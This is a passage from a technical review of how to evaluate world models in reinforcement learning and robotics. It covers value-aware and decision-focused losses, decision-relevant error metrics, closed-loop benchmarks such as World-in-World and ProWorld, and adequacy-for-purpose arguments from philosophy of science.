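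Such scores seem to be rare in machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers was accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly. Accuracy evaluates a classifier at only one threshold. At the usual threshold of 50%, a missed cancer and a false alarm count as equally bad.

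A forecast can also have a low error but come too late to be useful. In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) compare two forecasts of a signal that switches on and off, such as contact with a wall. One rises before each contact. The other repeats the latest reading, so it rises too late to help avoid a collision, but its measured error is lower in their example.

### Predicting the value of the next situation

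A world model has to predict a whole situation, often an image, rather than the probability of one event. Planning many steps ahead involves too many possible decisions to list. But a planner can summarise how good a situation is with a single number, its value, and an error in predicting the next situation matters only if it changes the expected value.

Suppose a robot is looking for a key, which is worth 10 to it. A drawer is empty with probability 0.5, contains a pen with probability 0.4 and contains the key with probability 0.1, so opening it has an expected value of 1. The robot's model is too simple to give pens and keys different probabilities.

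| | Empty | Pen | Key | Predicted value of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Best fit to the data | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Best fit to the value | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

If the robot could do something else worth 2, the model that fits the data best would lead it to open the drawer instead. The other model is badly wrong about how often the drawer is empty, but leads to the right choice. (If the robot later needed the pen, that model would be the misleading one.)

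Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed training models in this way in 2017, under the name value-aware model learning. For a value function V, the loss is

$$L(M) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\left[\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \text{model}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \text{true}}[V(s')]\Big)^2\right]$$

If V is the model's own value function, the difference inside the brackets is the quantity G from the value-difference identity. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the Kullback-Leibler divergence sets an upper limit on this loss. A model that predicts the full distribution almost perfectly will therefore predict values well, but it may have to learn many details that don't affect them.

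Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a definition of when a model is as good as the world itself. Many planning methods repeatedly apply an update that replaces the value of a situation with the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next situation:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s'}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

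Let 𝒯 be the update under the true environment and 𝒯̃ the update under the model. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

A planner that uses only these policies and functions will get the same results from the model as from the environment.

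As the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models qualify, and if the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model does. Small sets leave a designer a lot of freedom to choose a model that is simpler or easier to learn. For example, in a world with 100 situations, a prediction for one situation and action consists of 100 probabilities that add up to 1, so 99 of them can vary. Getting the expected value right for ten value functions fixes at most ten of these, which leaves at least 89.

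Grimm and colleagues also prove that the model with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent even when a value-equivalent model of the same type exists, as with the drawer. In experiments on moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole, they collected data with random actions, fitted models either by likelihood or by value equivalence, and tested the resulting policies. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues argue that the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that plays go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. That model learns to predict rewards, values and the choice of moves rather than future board positions or images.

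### Difficulties in training value-aware models

The most basic problem is that nobody knows the value function before the model exists. According to *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Farahmand and colleagues first minimised the worst error over a class of possible value functions. Farahmand's 2018 version instead uses the current value estimate, and alternates between updating the model and updating that estimate. This makes the target more specific, but a poor early estimate can direct training towards the wrong features of the environment.

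*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a further problem, which random sampling causes. Suppose an action leads to a situation worth 10 with probability 0.6 and to one worth 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 6. A common training method compares one situation drawn from the model with one real situation and squares the difference in their values. The loss on each comparison is then either 0 or 100. A perfect model's draw differs from the real outcome 48% of the time, so its average loss is 48. A model that always predicts the good outcome is wrong only 40% of the time, so its average loss is 40. Training therefore selects the overconfident model, which values the action at 10, and a planner using that model would prefer the action to a safe one worth 8.

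More data would not help, because the loss itself is biased. It is the sum of three terms: the squared error in expected value, the variance of the model's draws, and the variance of the real outcomes. In the example, these are 0 + 24 + 24 = 48 for the perfect model and 16 + 0 + 24 = 40 for the overconfident one. The variance of the real outcomes can't be changed, but it is the same for both models. Researchers can sample the model as often as they want, so Voelcker and colleagues estimate the variance of its draws and subtract it. The perfect model then has the lower loss, 24 against 40.

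This correction makes the loss suitable for training the model, but not for also training the value function, as MuZero's method does. When used to train the value function, the loss compares the value of one predicted situation with that of a different real one, and at best gets the average of the values right. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary method for the values. They also prove that a model without randomness can be enough to get the expected value right one step ahead, but in their experiments, models with randomness performed better in some environments.

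### Decision-focused learning

Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas applied the same idea to decisions that an optimisation program makes all at once, such as choosing the quickest route through a road network. Wei and colleagues describe this field, decision-focused learning, as training a model to predict the parameters of an optimisation problem that a program then solves. In the road example, the parameters are travel times.

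If ĉ is the list of predicted costs, c the list of true costs, x(ĉ) the best decision under the predictions and x(c) the truly best one, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(\hat c, c) = c \cdot x(\hat c) - c \cdot x(c)$$

This is the regret, which is 0 for the driver's model that forecasts 30 and 40 minutes and 10 for the model that forecasts 56 and 54.

Regret is hard to use in training. Neural networks learn through small adjustments that reduce the loss, but a small adjustment usually leaves the recommended route, and so the regret, unchanged. Let d be the predicted time saved by taking the motorway. The regret is 10 whenever d is below zero and 0 whenever it is above, so it doesn't show which way to adjust d.

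Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the regret with a smoother loss that is never lower than the regret. For the two routes, this loss is the larger of 0 and 10 − 2d, where d is the predicted saving in minutes from taking the faster route. The forecasts of 56 and 54 minutes give d = −2 and a loss of 14, and any adjustment that raises d reduces the loss. The loss reaches zero when d is 5, half the true saving. Equal errors in both forecasts still have no effect.

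### Errors in relevant and irrelevant variables

Value-aware and decision-focused losses are mainly used for training. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, propose a measure for testing trained models, whatever method produced them. They compare it with total prediction error in a small simulated world where they know exactly which variables matter.

An agent on an 8 × 8 grid must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve variables describe each situation. Six matter for the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six are a colour, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two distracting objects.

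Decision-relevant prediction error is the weighted average of the squared error on the six relevant variables over ten predicted steps. Each variable's weight depends on how much changing it would change the value of the situation, though weighting all six equally worked just as well in the experiment. Total error weights all twelve variables equally.

Wang and colleagues tested 55 models with the same planner. Seven were neural networks trained on data. The other 48 used the true rules of the world plus random noise, with different amounts on the relevant and irrelevant variables. Across all 55, the rank correlation with planning success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error.

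| Model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules, no added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant variables only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on relevant variables | 0.152 | about 0.23 | 37% |

The success rates of the last two models differ by 60 percentage points, although their total errors differ by less than 1%. Small errors in relevant variables were also harmless, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest square.

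The planner reads only the relevant variables, so errors on the others can't affect it, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is true by definition. The high correlation also comes almost entirely from the 48 artificial models. Among the seven trained networks, both error measures had a correlation of +0.43 with performance, so networks with larger errors tended to do slightly better, though seven networks are too few to establish a trend.

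One of these networks had learned to predict only the relevant variables. It had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven but succeeded 4% of the time, because its predictions drifted into situations unlike its training data. A separate network was trained only on random actions. The agent picked up the key so rarely in that data that the network never learned what happens next. Its average errors were small on every variable, but the agent never reached the goal using it. As with the crashes in LunarLander, the average error can be small even when the model is wrong about a rare event on which the whole plan depends.

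Which variables matter also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the colour and a model with noise on the flipping bit. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In a new task, the colour determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. The model with noise on the colour fell to 82%, although its total error was slightly lower than the other model's, while the other model stayed at 97%. Because the two models tied in the original task, this is not a reversal of the ranking, as Wang and colleagues call it.

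They then tried to estimate the relevance weights without using their knowledge of the world. They trained a value function on a learned model and measured how much its output changed when they replaced each variable. The method put 39% to 42% of the weight on irrelevant variables, and the resulting error measure correlated with success at −0.24, no better than total error. Estimating which variables matter was therefore about as hard as building a good model.

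Guessing which variables are relevant is also risky. Among the 48 artificial models, wrongly including the colour weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables made no difference, but only because the noise affected all six in proportion. A trained network may predict some of them much better than others, so leaving some out could matter.

### Errors shared by all actions and errors that differ between them

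A tester who doesn't know which variables matter can still ask whether a model gets the differences between actions right. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, start a simulation from one situation, try K different action sequences and compare the model's prediction for each with the actual result. For sequence j, let e_j be the predicted result minus the actual one, and let ē be the average of these errors. Writing each error as ē + (e_j − ē) and squaring gives

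$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|e_j\|^2 = \|\bar e\|^2 + \frac{2}{K}\,\bar e \cdot \sum_j (e_j - \bar e) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|e_j - \bar e\|^2$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from an average add up to zero. The mean squared error is therefore the sum of a part shared by all the actions and a part that differs between them. One of the driver's two models has errors of −20 and −20 minutes, which are entirely shared, and the other has errors of +6 and −6 minutes, which are entirely action-specific.

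With travel times, the shared part of the error can't affect the choice. But many world models predict a position or an internal representation of an image, and the planner then calculates its distance from the goal, so a shared error can change which action ranks best. Suppose the goal is at 0 on a line, and two actions would end at 1 and −2. The first is better because it ends closer to the goal. If the model places both results 2 units too far to the right, it predicts 3 and 0, and the planner chooses the second. In several dimensions, a shared error doesn't change the ranking if it is at right angles to the differences between the predicted results.

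Min and colleagues tested four types of world model on four simulated tasks. For each task, they used 256 starting situations with 300 candidate action sequences each. The shared part of the error was larger than the action-specific part in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. They then used the actual results to correct one part or the other, and checked how well the corrected predictions ranked the candidates.

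In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the action-specific part gave both a better ranking and a better set of top candidates, despite leaving more total error. Correcting the shared part was not clearly better on either measure in any of the 16, but most of the remaining comparisons were inconclusive.

This comparison doesn't show which part researchers should try to fix, because correcting the action-specific part used the actual results of all 300 candidates, while correcting the shared part used only their average. In a separate study with another model, LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks when the simulated agent carried out the average of the best-rated action sequences. The sizes of the two parts also depend on the candidates. When Min and colleagues used a different set of four action sequences per start, the action-specific part was larger in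 15 of 16 combinations.

Sometimes the main problem is the planner's distance measure rather than the model's predictions. On Cube, a block-moving task, the distance measure ranked the candidates barely better than chance even when it received the actual results, so a perfect predictor would not have fixed the ranking. On Reacher, where the task is to position a jointed arm, the predictions were the weak point. Replacing LeWorldModel's predictions with the actual results raised the rank correlation with true performance from 0.46 to 0.98.

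Squared error can also favour models that understate the differences between actions. On a block-pushing task, one model predicted differences of almost exactly the right size but mostly in the wrong direction. Its action-specific error was 34% higher than if it had predicted the same result for every action. Training can reduce such an error by shrinking the predicted differences, without improving their direction.

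Min and colleagues tried to improve the action-specific predictions with new training objectives, in 72 training runs. Some of these predictions improved, but none of the comparisons with ordinary training showed a clear gain or loss in planning success. On Reacher, for example, one objective reduced the action-specific error by 8.4%, while the success rate in closed-loop tests changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to +3.5.

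### What a tester needs to know

Each of these measures requires information that total prediction error does not.

| Measure | Information required |
|---|---|
| Brier score limited to plausible thresholds | the approximate relative cost of the two mistakes |
| Value-aware loss | a reward and an estimate of the value function |
| Decision-focused loss | the available options and what each would have cost |
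| Decision-relevant prediction error | a list of the variables that matter for the task |
| Shared and action-specific error | the results of several actions from the same situation |

The harm done by mistakes is often the easiest quantity to obtain, since a doctor can usually give a rough range for it. The decision-focused loss works for travel times because traffic sensors also record travel times on the roads the driver didn't take, whereas a bank has no repayment records for the loans it refused.

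Comparing several actions from exactly the same situation generally requires a simulator. A physical robot can't return a spilled drink to the glass, and stored records usually contain only one action from each situation. Comparing different actions from similar situations reintroduces confounding.

Even with all this information, the result depends on the test data. For example, when tested on its agent's own actions, model C has no value-aware error either.

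## Testing world models by running the agent

A closed-loop test measures whether the agent completes its task, so nobody has to decide in advance which prediction errors matter. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommended a small amount of such testing after none of their offline measures predicted which lunar-landing models would fail. Larger closed-loop tests now exist for models that predict video, abstract features of images, or a robot's camera views.

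### The protocol

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop similar to model predictive control to test models that predict images or video. A proposal policy suggests several action sequences, and a program translates each one into the world model's input format, which may be a text description, a camera path or low-level commands. In a camera path, for example, one step forward becomes a movement of 0.2 metres. The world model predicts the resulting views, and a scoring policy compares them with the goal and picks a sequence. The agent carries out all or part of that sequence and replans from what it actually sees.

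When the episode ends, the tester scores task success. The real outcomes can come from a physical robot or, as in World-in-World, from a conventional simulator.

### Helping an agent or replacing the world

In this loop the world model helps an agent plan. It can also replace the real environment when a tester compares policies. The policy being tested then chooses its own actions, and the model generates everything the policy sees after the first observation. Hou and colleagues make a similar distinction in the robot literature.

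The two uses have different criteria for success. A planning aid is good if the agent succeeds more often with it than without it. A stand-in is good if success rates in the model match those in the world, or at least rank the policies in the same order. Suppose three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in the world, and 60%, 75% and 90% of the time in the model. The model overestimates all three but ranks them correctly, so a tester can use it to pick the best policy but not to decide whether the first is reliable enough to use.

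A model may do well in one role and badly in the other. A planner can correct its course after every real observation, whereas a stand-in must rely on its own predictions for the whole episode. The stand-in also has to predict the mistakes of weak policies, which a planner with good proposals may never need to consider. *Beckmann World Models* (Lee, Agarwal and Suh, 2026) therefore measures the accuracy of estimated policy scores separately from planning performance. On a block-pushing task scored from 0 to 1, its model's estimates of policy scores were off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.02 and 0.03 for two versions of a rival model.

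### Attractive predictions and useful ones

World-in-World has four environments. In the first, an agent must identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. In the second, it must find the spot where someone took a given photograph. In the third, it must explore a building to answer questions about it. The fourth consists of four tasks for a robot arm. The main agent is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. Zhang and colleagues ran it alone and with various image and video generators as its world model. They used some generators as released and trained others further on records of actions and the resulting views.

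| Task | Agent alone | Best off-the-shelf model | Best model after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an object (551 episodes) | 50.3% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Find the spot in a photograph (144 episodes) | 35.4% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Answer a question (184 questions, score out of 100) | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Control a robot arm (200 episodes) | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

World models helped most where the agent mainly needed to know how a scene would look from another position. On the robot tasks, they added four successes in 200 episodes. Zhang and colleagues think the gain was smaller there because contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of view.

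Realistic images contributed little to the agent's success. Without further training, the openly available video generators scored 55% to 60% on object identification, while two older and much smaller models that generate single images scored 57% and 58%. Zhang and colleagues also rated visual quality with two programs trained to match human preferences, and found that models with higher ratings did not reliably have higher success rates.

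Success did correlate positively with what the paper calls controllability, which is how closely the predicted views resembled what the agent would really have seen after the same actions. The main text doesn't say how strong the correlation is. Controllability is a form of prediction accuracy, so the result still supports judging a model by its accuracy, though it is evidence against judging one by how good its predictions look. Detailed control inputs were also not essential. Runway Gen4, the best model for identifying objects, received its actions only as text and had no further training.

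Further training on records of actions raised the success rate of the generator Wan2.1 from 58.3% to 62.6% on object identification and from 38.2% to 45.1% on finding the photographed spot. Increasing the number of records from 400 to 80,000 raised its identification rate from 60.3% to 63.3%. A newer generator, trained on substantially more web video, did no better than Wan2.1 after both had been trained on 40,000 records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding action data is more worthwhile than improving the generator. Each of these identification rates has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

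The comparison is also confounded, because the further-trained models received a panoramic image while most of the off-the-shelf models received an ordinary front view. Zhang and colleagues also tested some further-trained models with the front view. Wan2.1 still did much better than its off-the-shelf version, scoring 62.3% and 48.6% on the two tasks. But SVD, a smaller generator, lost its advantage. It scored 57.9% on object identification, against 57.7% off the shelf, and did slightly worse than its off-the-shelf version at finding the photographed spot. The action data clearly helped Wan2.1, but SVD's gain may have come from the wider view.

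### Goals beyond the end of the prediction

The agents in World-in-World mostly needed to look a few steps ahead. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, the reproduction of LeWorldModel, tested goals that were further away. LeWorldModel predicts an internal representation of the next image. In this test, it guides a dot through two rooms connected by a door. The table shows the share of 50 episodes in which the dot reached its goal. An error of 1 means the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves.

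| Model version | One-step error | Goal 25 steps ahead, 50 allowed | Goal 100 steps ahead, 50 allowed | Goal 100 steps ahead, 150 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reproduction | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original authors' release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Versions with lower error succeeded more often on near goals, but on distant goals the least accurate version did best. Choosing the version with the lowest one-step error would have given a success rate of 20% on distant goals instead of 54%. According to the paper's text, that version was the worst of the three, but it came second in the reported results, with a lead over the third that could easily be due to chance.

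With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate versions overshot the distant goals and ended up further from them, on average, than an agent moving at random. The paper suggests that an accurate model may lead the planner to choose extreme movements, but it didn't test this. The early version's shorter history is another possible reason.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) examines the effect of distance more systematically. The researchers took moments from successful demonstrations on simulated robot tasks and compared the expert's next actions with 100 random sequences. The model predicted the result of each sequence, and they ranked the sequences by how close any predicted state came to a later moment in the demonstration. The table gives the percentage of random sequences that ranked above the expert's, which would be 50% by chance.

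| Steps the model predicts | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 10 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 32.9% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0% | 15.7% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

The ranking gets worse when the target lies well beyond the last predicted step. When the task was closing a drawer, with five predicted steps and a target 20 steps ahead, 75% of the random sequences ranked above the expert's, which is worse than chance. Predicting as far as the target fixed this, but using a predictor 81 times larger did not, even though its prediction error was lower.

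Alrasheed and colleagues found a similar decline when they sampled from 2,958 recorded episodes of a real robot arm. Their models could reliably pick out the recorded actions only for targets up to five frames (one second) ahead, and some could not do so at any distance. V-JEPA 2-AC, a published model used without retraining, favoured the recorded actions one frame ahead but was close to chance at ten. No robot acted on these predictions. The recordings also have no success labels, so the recorded actions weren't necessarily good ones.

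To test whether prediction errors were the cause, the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. They then ran the planner on 16 tasks, with five predicted steps and targets taken from an expert's run.

| Predictor | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 76% | 40% |
| Simulator | 92% | 41% |

Perfect prediction added 16 percentage points for near targets but only one for far targets, so a better model would hardly have helped with the far ones. The problem was that the planner judged a short prediction by its distance from a remote target. A gripper may have to move away from its final position to grasp an object first, and this measure penalises the detour. Many sequences also end at about the same distance from a remote target, so the planner has little basis for choosing between them.

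The LeWorldModel planner planned 25 steps ahead, so the distant goals in that test were also far beyond the range of its predictions. That may be why accuracy stopped helping, but it doesn't explain why the least accurate version did so well.

The tasks that Alrasheed and colleagues used take an expert 16 to 53 steps. When the planner had only an image of the finished task and predicted five steps, it succeeded in 30% of episodes. Predicting 30 steps raised this to 47%, even though the planner evaluated fewer sequences to keep computation the same. With six times the computation, it reached 52%. To reach the 76% in the table, the planner needed a nearby target at every step, taken from an expert's solution to the same episode.

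### Comparing policies inside a model

Trials on physical robots are slow, partly because someone has to reset the scene after each one. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model designed to replace these trials. Starting from one real observation, the model predicts the views from several cameras and the robot's state, such as its joint positions. The policy responds to these predictions, and the loop continues for about 25 rounds.

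Wang and colleagues ran three policies on four tasks, both on a real robot and in three world models. They compared the real and predicted success rates for the 12 combinations of policy and task. The rank correlation in the table depends only on the order of the success rates.

| World model | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 |
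| ProWorld without failure data | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| ProWorld | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Demonstrations mostly show successful grasps, so a model trained on them may predict that an object will rise with the gripper even when the gripper misses it. To add failures, Wang and colleagues replayed successful runs in a physics simulator with the arm slightly out of place, and kept the runs in which the object barely rose. These runs made up a tenth of the data in the model's final training for the target robot.

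Adding failure data changed the correlation very little and mainly affected predictions for weak policies. According to the straight lines the researchers fitted to the results, a policy that always fails in reality would succeed 18% of the time in the model without failure data and 11% of the time in the model with it. For a policy with a real success rate of 80%, the two versions predict 79% and 76%. The correlation can barely change despite this improvement because it measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever the line's slope and height.

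Most of ProWorld's lead over the other two models must have another cause. Wang and colleagues had trained it on recordings of the same robot and tasks, and they don't say whether the other models received the same training. If the other models didn't, the comparison is better evidence of the value of those recordings than of ProWorld's design.

The correlation of 0.95 also doesn't show that ProWorld's predictions would identify the best policy for a given task. Suppose two policies succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 10% of the time on a hard one. A model that swaps the two policies' success rates on each task ranks them wrongly both times, but its four predictions still have a correlation of 0.96 with the real rates because they are higher for the easy task. Correlations within each task would be a better test, but with three policies per task they would be very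 imprecise. The real success rates are also uncertain because they come from 200 trials, or about 17 per combination of policy and task, so a rate of 50% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

It can also be hard to tell whether a policy succeeded inside a video model. A conventional simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can check whether the robot lifted the cup. A video model only produces images. Wang and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge success in these 12 comparisons and had people judge it in a second set of tests. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that present world models and found only six whose models let a user look up the state of objects or their physical properties during a run.

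### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate depends on the whole agent, including its proposals, its world model, its measure of progress and its computing budget. In World-in-World, for example, the same further-trained version of SVD raised the success rate on the robot tasks by 2 percentage points with one base policy and by 21 with a weaker one. On object identification, increasing the number of predictions per episode from 3 to 11 raised SVD's success rate from 53.4% to 61.0% with no change to the model. In Tran and colleagues' driving tests, the best predictor also depended on how much time the planner had. Replacing one part with a perfect version, as Alrasheed and colleagues did with the simulator, is probably the clearest way to find out which part is at fault.

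The choice of goals can matter even more than the model. When *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* tested the released LeWorldModel on 50 episodes with goals 25 steps ahead, the model succeeded in 84% of them. It succeeded in only 8% of the same episodes when the goal was the destination of the original recording, despite being allowed three times as many steps. With goals 100 steps ahead, the planner mostly had to go wherever a failed attempt had happened to stop. This is because recordings stop after 101 frames, so only those that ran to the limit contain such a goal, and in 98.5% of those, the agent that made the recording had failed to reach its own destination.

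Small differences in the images can also make a test invalid. For three training runs, the reproduction tested planning in a simplified copy of the two rooms, with a slightly different border and door. The model succeeded less often than random actions did, although it could still locate the dot almost perfectly in the original images. The low scores came from the unfamiliar images rather than from poor planning.

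A finding about one trained model may not apply to the next. One early version reached 79% of goals in the same room but only 40% of equally distant goals in the other room, which suggested that it had trouble planning around walls. In the corrected version, the figures were 15% and 21%. A simple program that knew the true positions reached all of these goals, so the agent's regret is its shortfall from 100%. Few tests include such a reference, and without one a low score might only mean that the tasks are impossible in the time allowed.

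Precise results require many episodes. The corrected and released versions of LeWorldModel reached 94% and 84% of the near goals, but with 50 episodes this difference is not statistically significant. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% probability would take roughly 150 separate episodes per model, which is manageable in a simple simulator but a lot of work with a physical robot. Error measures computed from stored predictions take much less work, so they are still useful for narrowing down the candidates if someone has checked that they track success on the task.

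A high success rate also doesn't show that the agent needed a world model. Jena and colleagues checked whether 160 benchmarks compare an agent that has a world model with a direct policy, which chooses actions without one, under the same conditions. They found an explicit comparison in 11 and a partial one in another 11. The first count seems too high, because at least five of those 11 benchmarks are reasoning tests from 2019 to 2022 in which no robot acts. Jena and colleagues class World-in-World as partial. It runs its agents with and without a world model, but the agents with one also use more computation and, in some cases, a wider view.

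Alrasheed and colleagues made one of the more direct comparisons, testing a robot policy with and without a world model on the 16 tasks. The policy, which maps images and instructions straight to actions, succeeded in 65% of episodes on its own. When it proposed eight action sequences at each step and the world model chose among them, success rose to 77% and didn't fall on any task. When an untrained model chose, the agent did worse than the policy alone, so the gain depended on what the model had learned. On tasks with new objects or movements, success was close to zero with or without the model, which can't help if all the proposals are bad.

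However, the world model chose actions by comparing its predictions with nearby targets from an expert's run, and the policy on its own had no such targets. The experiment shows that a world model can use these targets well, but not that it beats a direct policy that also has them. Jena and colleagues propose measuring the world model's gain over a matched direct policy separately for each ability, such as remembering hidden objects or planning over long periods. For a fair match, both agents would need the same information and a similar amount of computation.

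## Whether a model should be judged relative to a goal

In a closed-loop test, a model's score depends on how well its agent achieves a given goal. The same model may be of little use for another goal, or to a person who wants to check what the agent is about to do. On one view this doesn't matter, because a model is a tool and only needs to work for its intended purpose. The alternative is to judge a model by how accurately it describes the world, regardless of what the model is used for.

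### Accuracy about what?

Suppose a hiker can take one of two maps of a mountain. One gives the species and position of every tree but leaves out the paths and cliffs. The other shows only the paths and cliffs. The tree map contains far more correct information, so it would probably score higher on a test of random facts about the mountain. But it won't help the hiker reach the summit, or do almost anything else there, because nearly every goal requires staying away from the cliffs. A more accurate model can therefore be less useful, even on average over many goals.

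One reply is that the test was badly chosen. Which model is most accurate depends on which questions the tester asks and how often. The natural questions to ask are the ones the agent needs to answer when it decides what to do, and the path map is more accurate on those. On this view, the more accurate model is again the more useful one, but only because the agent's goal was used to pick the questions.

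There is also the practical problem that nobody knows in advance exactly which questions the agent will face. The questions partly depend on the model, because its predictions influence where the agent goes next. Developers therefore usually train and test on whatever data they have. If most of that data is about trees, a model with limited capacity will mostly learn about trees.

Greater accuracy can make decisions worse even when the extra information is relevant. Before a database program runs a query, it estimates how long many possible plans would take and picks the one with the shortest estimate. More detailed statistics about the data usually improve the choice, but occasionally lead to a slower plan. This can happen if two errors had cancelled each other out and the new statistics correct only one of them.

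### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that scientists should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Most scientific models contain simplifications known to be false, so a good fit with observations can't show that the whole model is true. If people treat a good fit as support for the model in general, they may trust its other results without good reason.

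Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose that time. It is adequate for a type of use if certain users are very likely to achieve the purpose when they apply it in a certain way and in certain circumstances. For example, a storm-surge model might be adequate for US hurricane forecasters who need to know whether the sea will exceed a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. It could be inadequate for the same purpose in a different climate.

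On this view, a good match with the world isn't enough. A set of equations may be very accurate but too complex to give its users an explanation. Parker also discusses a model for ranking water policies in the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. The model had to be fast as well as accurate, because the planners wanted to explore many options within a five-year programme. Speed mattered for the same reason in Tran and colleagues' driving tests.

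Adequacy is also harder than accuracy to assess piece by piece. A tester can measure accuracy one variable at a time, but a large error in one part of a model may be harmless if another part compensates for it.

Sometimes a tester can check directly whether a model is adequate for its purpose by using it for that purpose many times. In other cases this is impossible or dangerous. For example, directly testing a model of how radioactive material spreads after a nuclear accident would require an accident. Scientists can instead test the model on other materials in other places, but success on flat ground is weak evidence that it will work for a reactor in the hills.

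Climate scientists have recently judged models relative to a goal. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave some models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

Judging something relative to a goal is harder when the people who produce it don't know how others will use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard for processed scientific data when different people generate and use the data. Developers who release a world model for anyone to download are in a similar position.

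### What happens away from the familiar policy

Even when we know who will use a model, that user's goal may change. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed their bacteria's preference, the goal-directed ones learned a different part of the table. A bacterium whose preference changed after learning might therefore know least about the moves it now needed.

A model can also fail for a new policy when the goal stays the same. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined this in MuZero, the game-playing program whose model predicts rewards, values and choices of move. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent at several stages of training. Nothing in these environments is random, so each sequence of actions from a given situation has one correct total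 reward. The researchers measured how far the model's prediction was from that total.

For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew as the sequences lengthened, up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. MuZero trains its model over these same lengths, so the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data.

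He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. In all three, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also had large errors when evaluating the same agent's later policies. This limits planning, because a planner can't identify a better policy if the model predicts its value wrongly. The effect was less clear in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

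In the last experiment, He and colleagues tested planning itself. MuZero normally searches using a learned policy that suggests promising moves. They compared this guided search with a free search that treated all moves as equally promising. In both searches, they replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random continuations inside the model, so that the results would depend more on the model.

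| Environment | Free search with the learned model | Guided search with the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | worked to some extent, but far worse than with a perfect model | better than the learned policy alone, given enough search |
| Lunar Lander | failed completely | better than the learned policy alone, given enough search |
| Breakout | failed completely | no better than the learned policy alone |

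The guidance seems to help partly by keeping the search close to familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, the researchers confirmed that the guided search led to smaller prediction errors than the free one.

This is good evidence that a model can support one policy well and be unreliable for others, but it doesn't show that training on rewards and values causes the unreliability. A model trained to predict images would also have little data on actions the agent rarely takes, and He and colleagues did not test one. They suspect that such models might generalise better from small amounts of data, but leave the comparison to future research.

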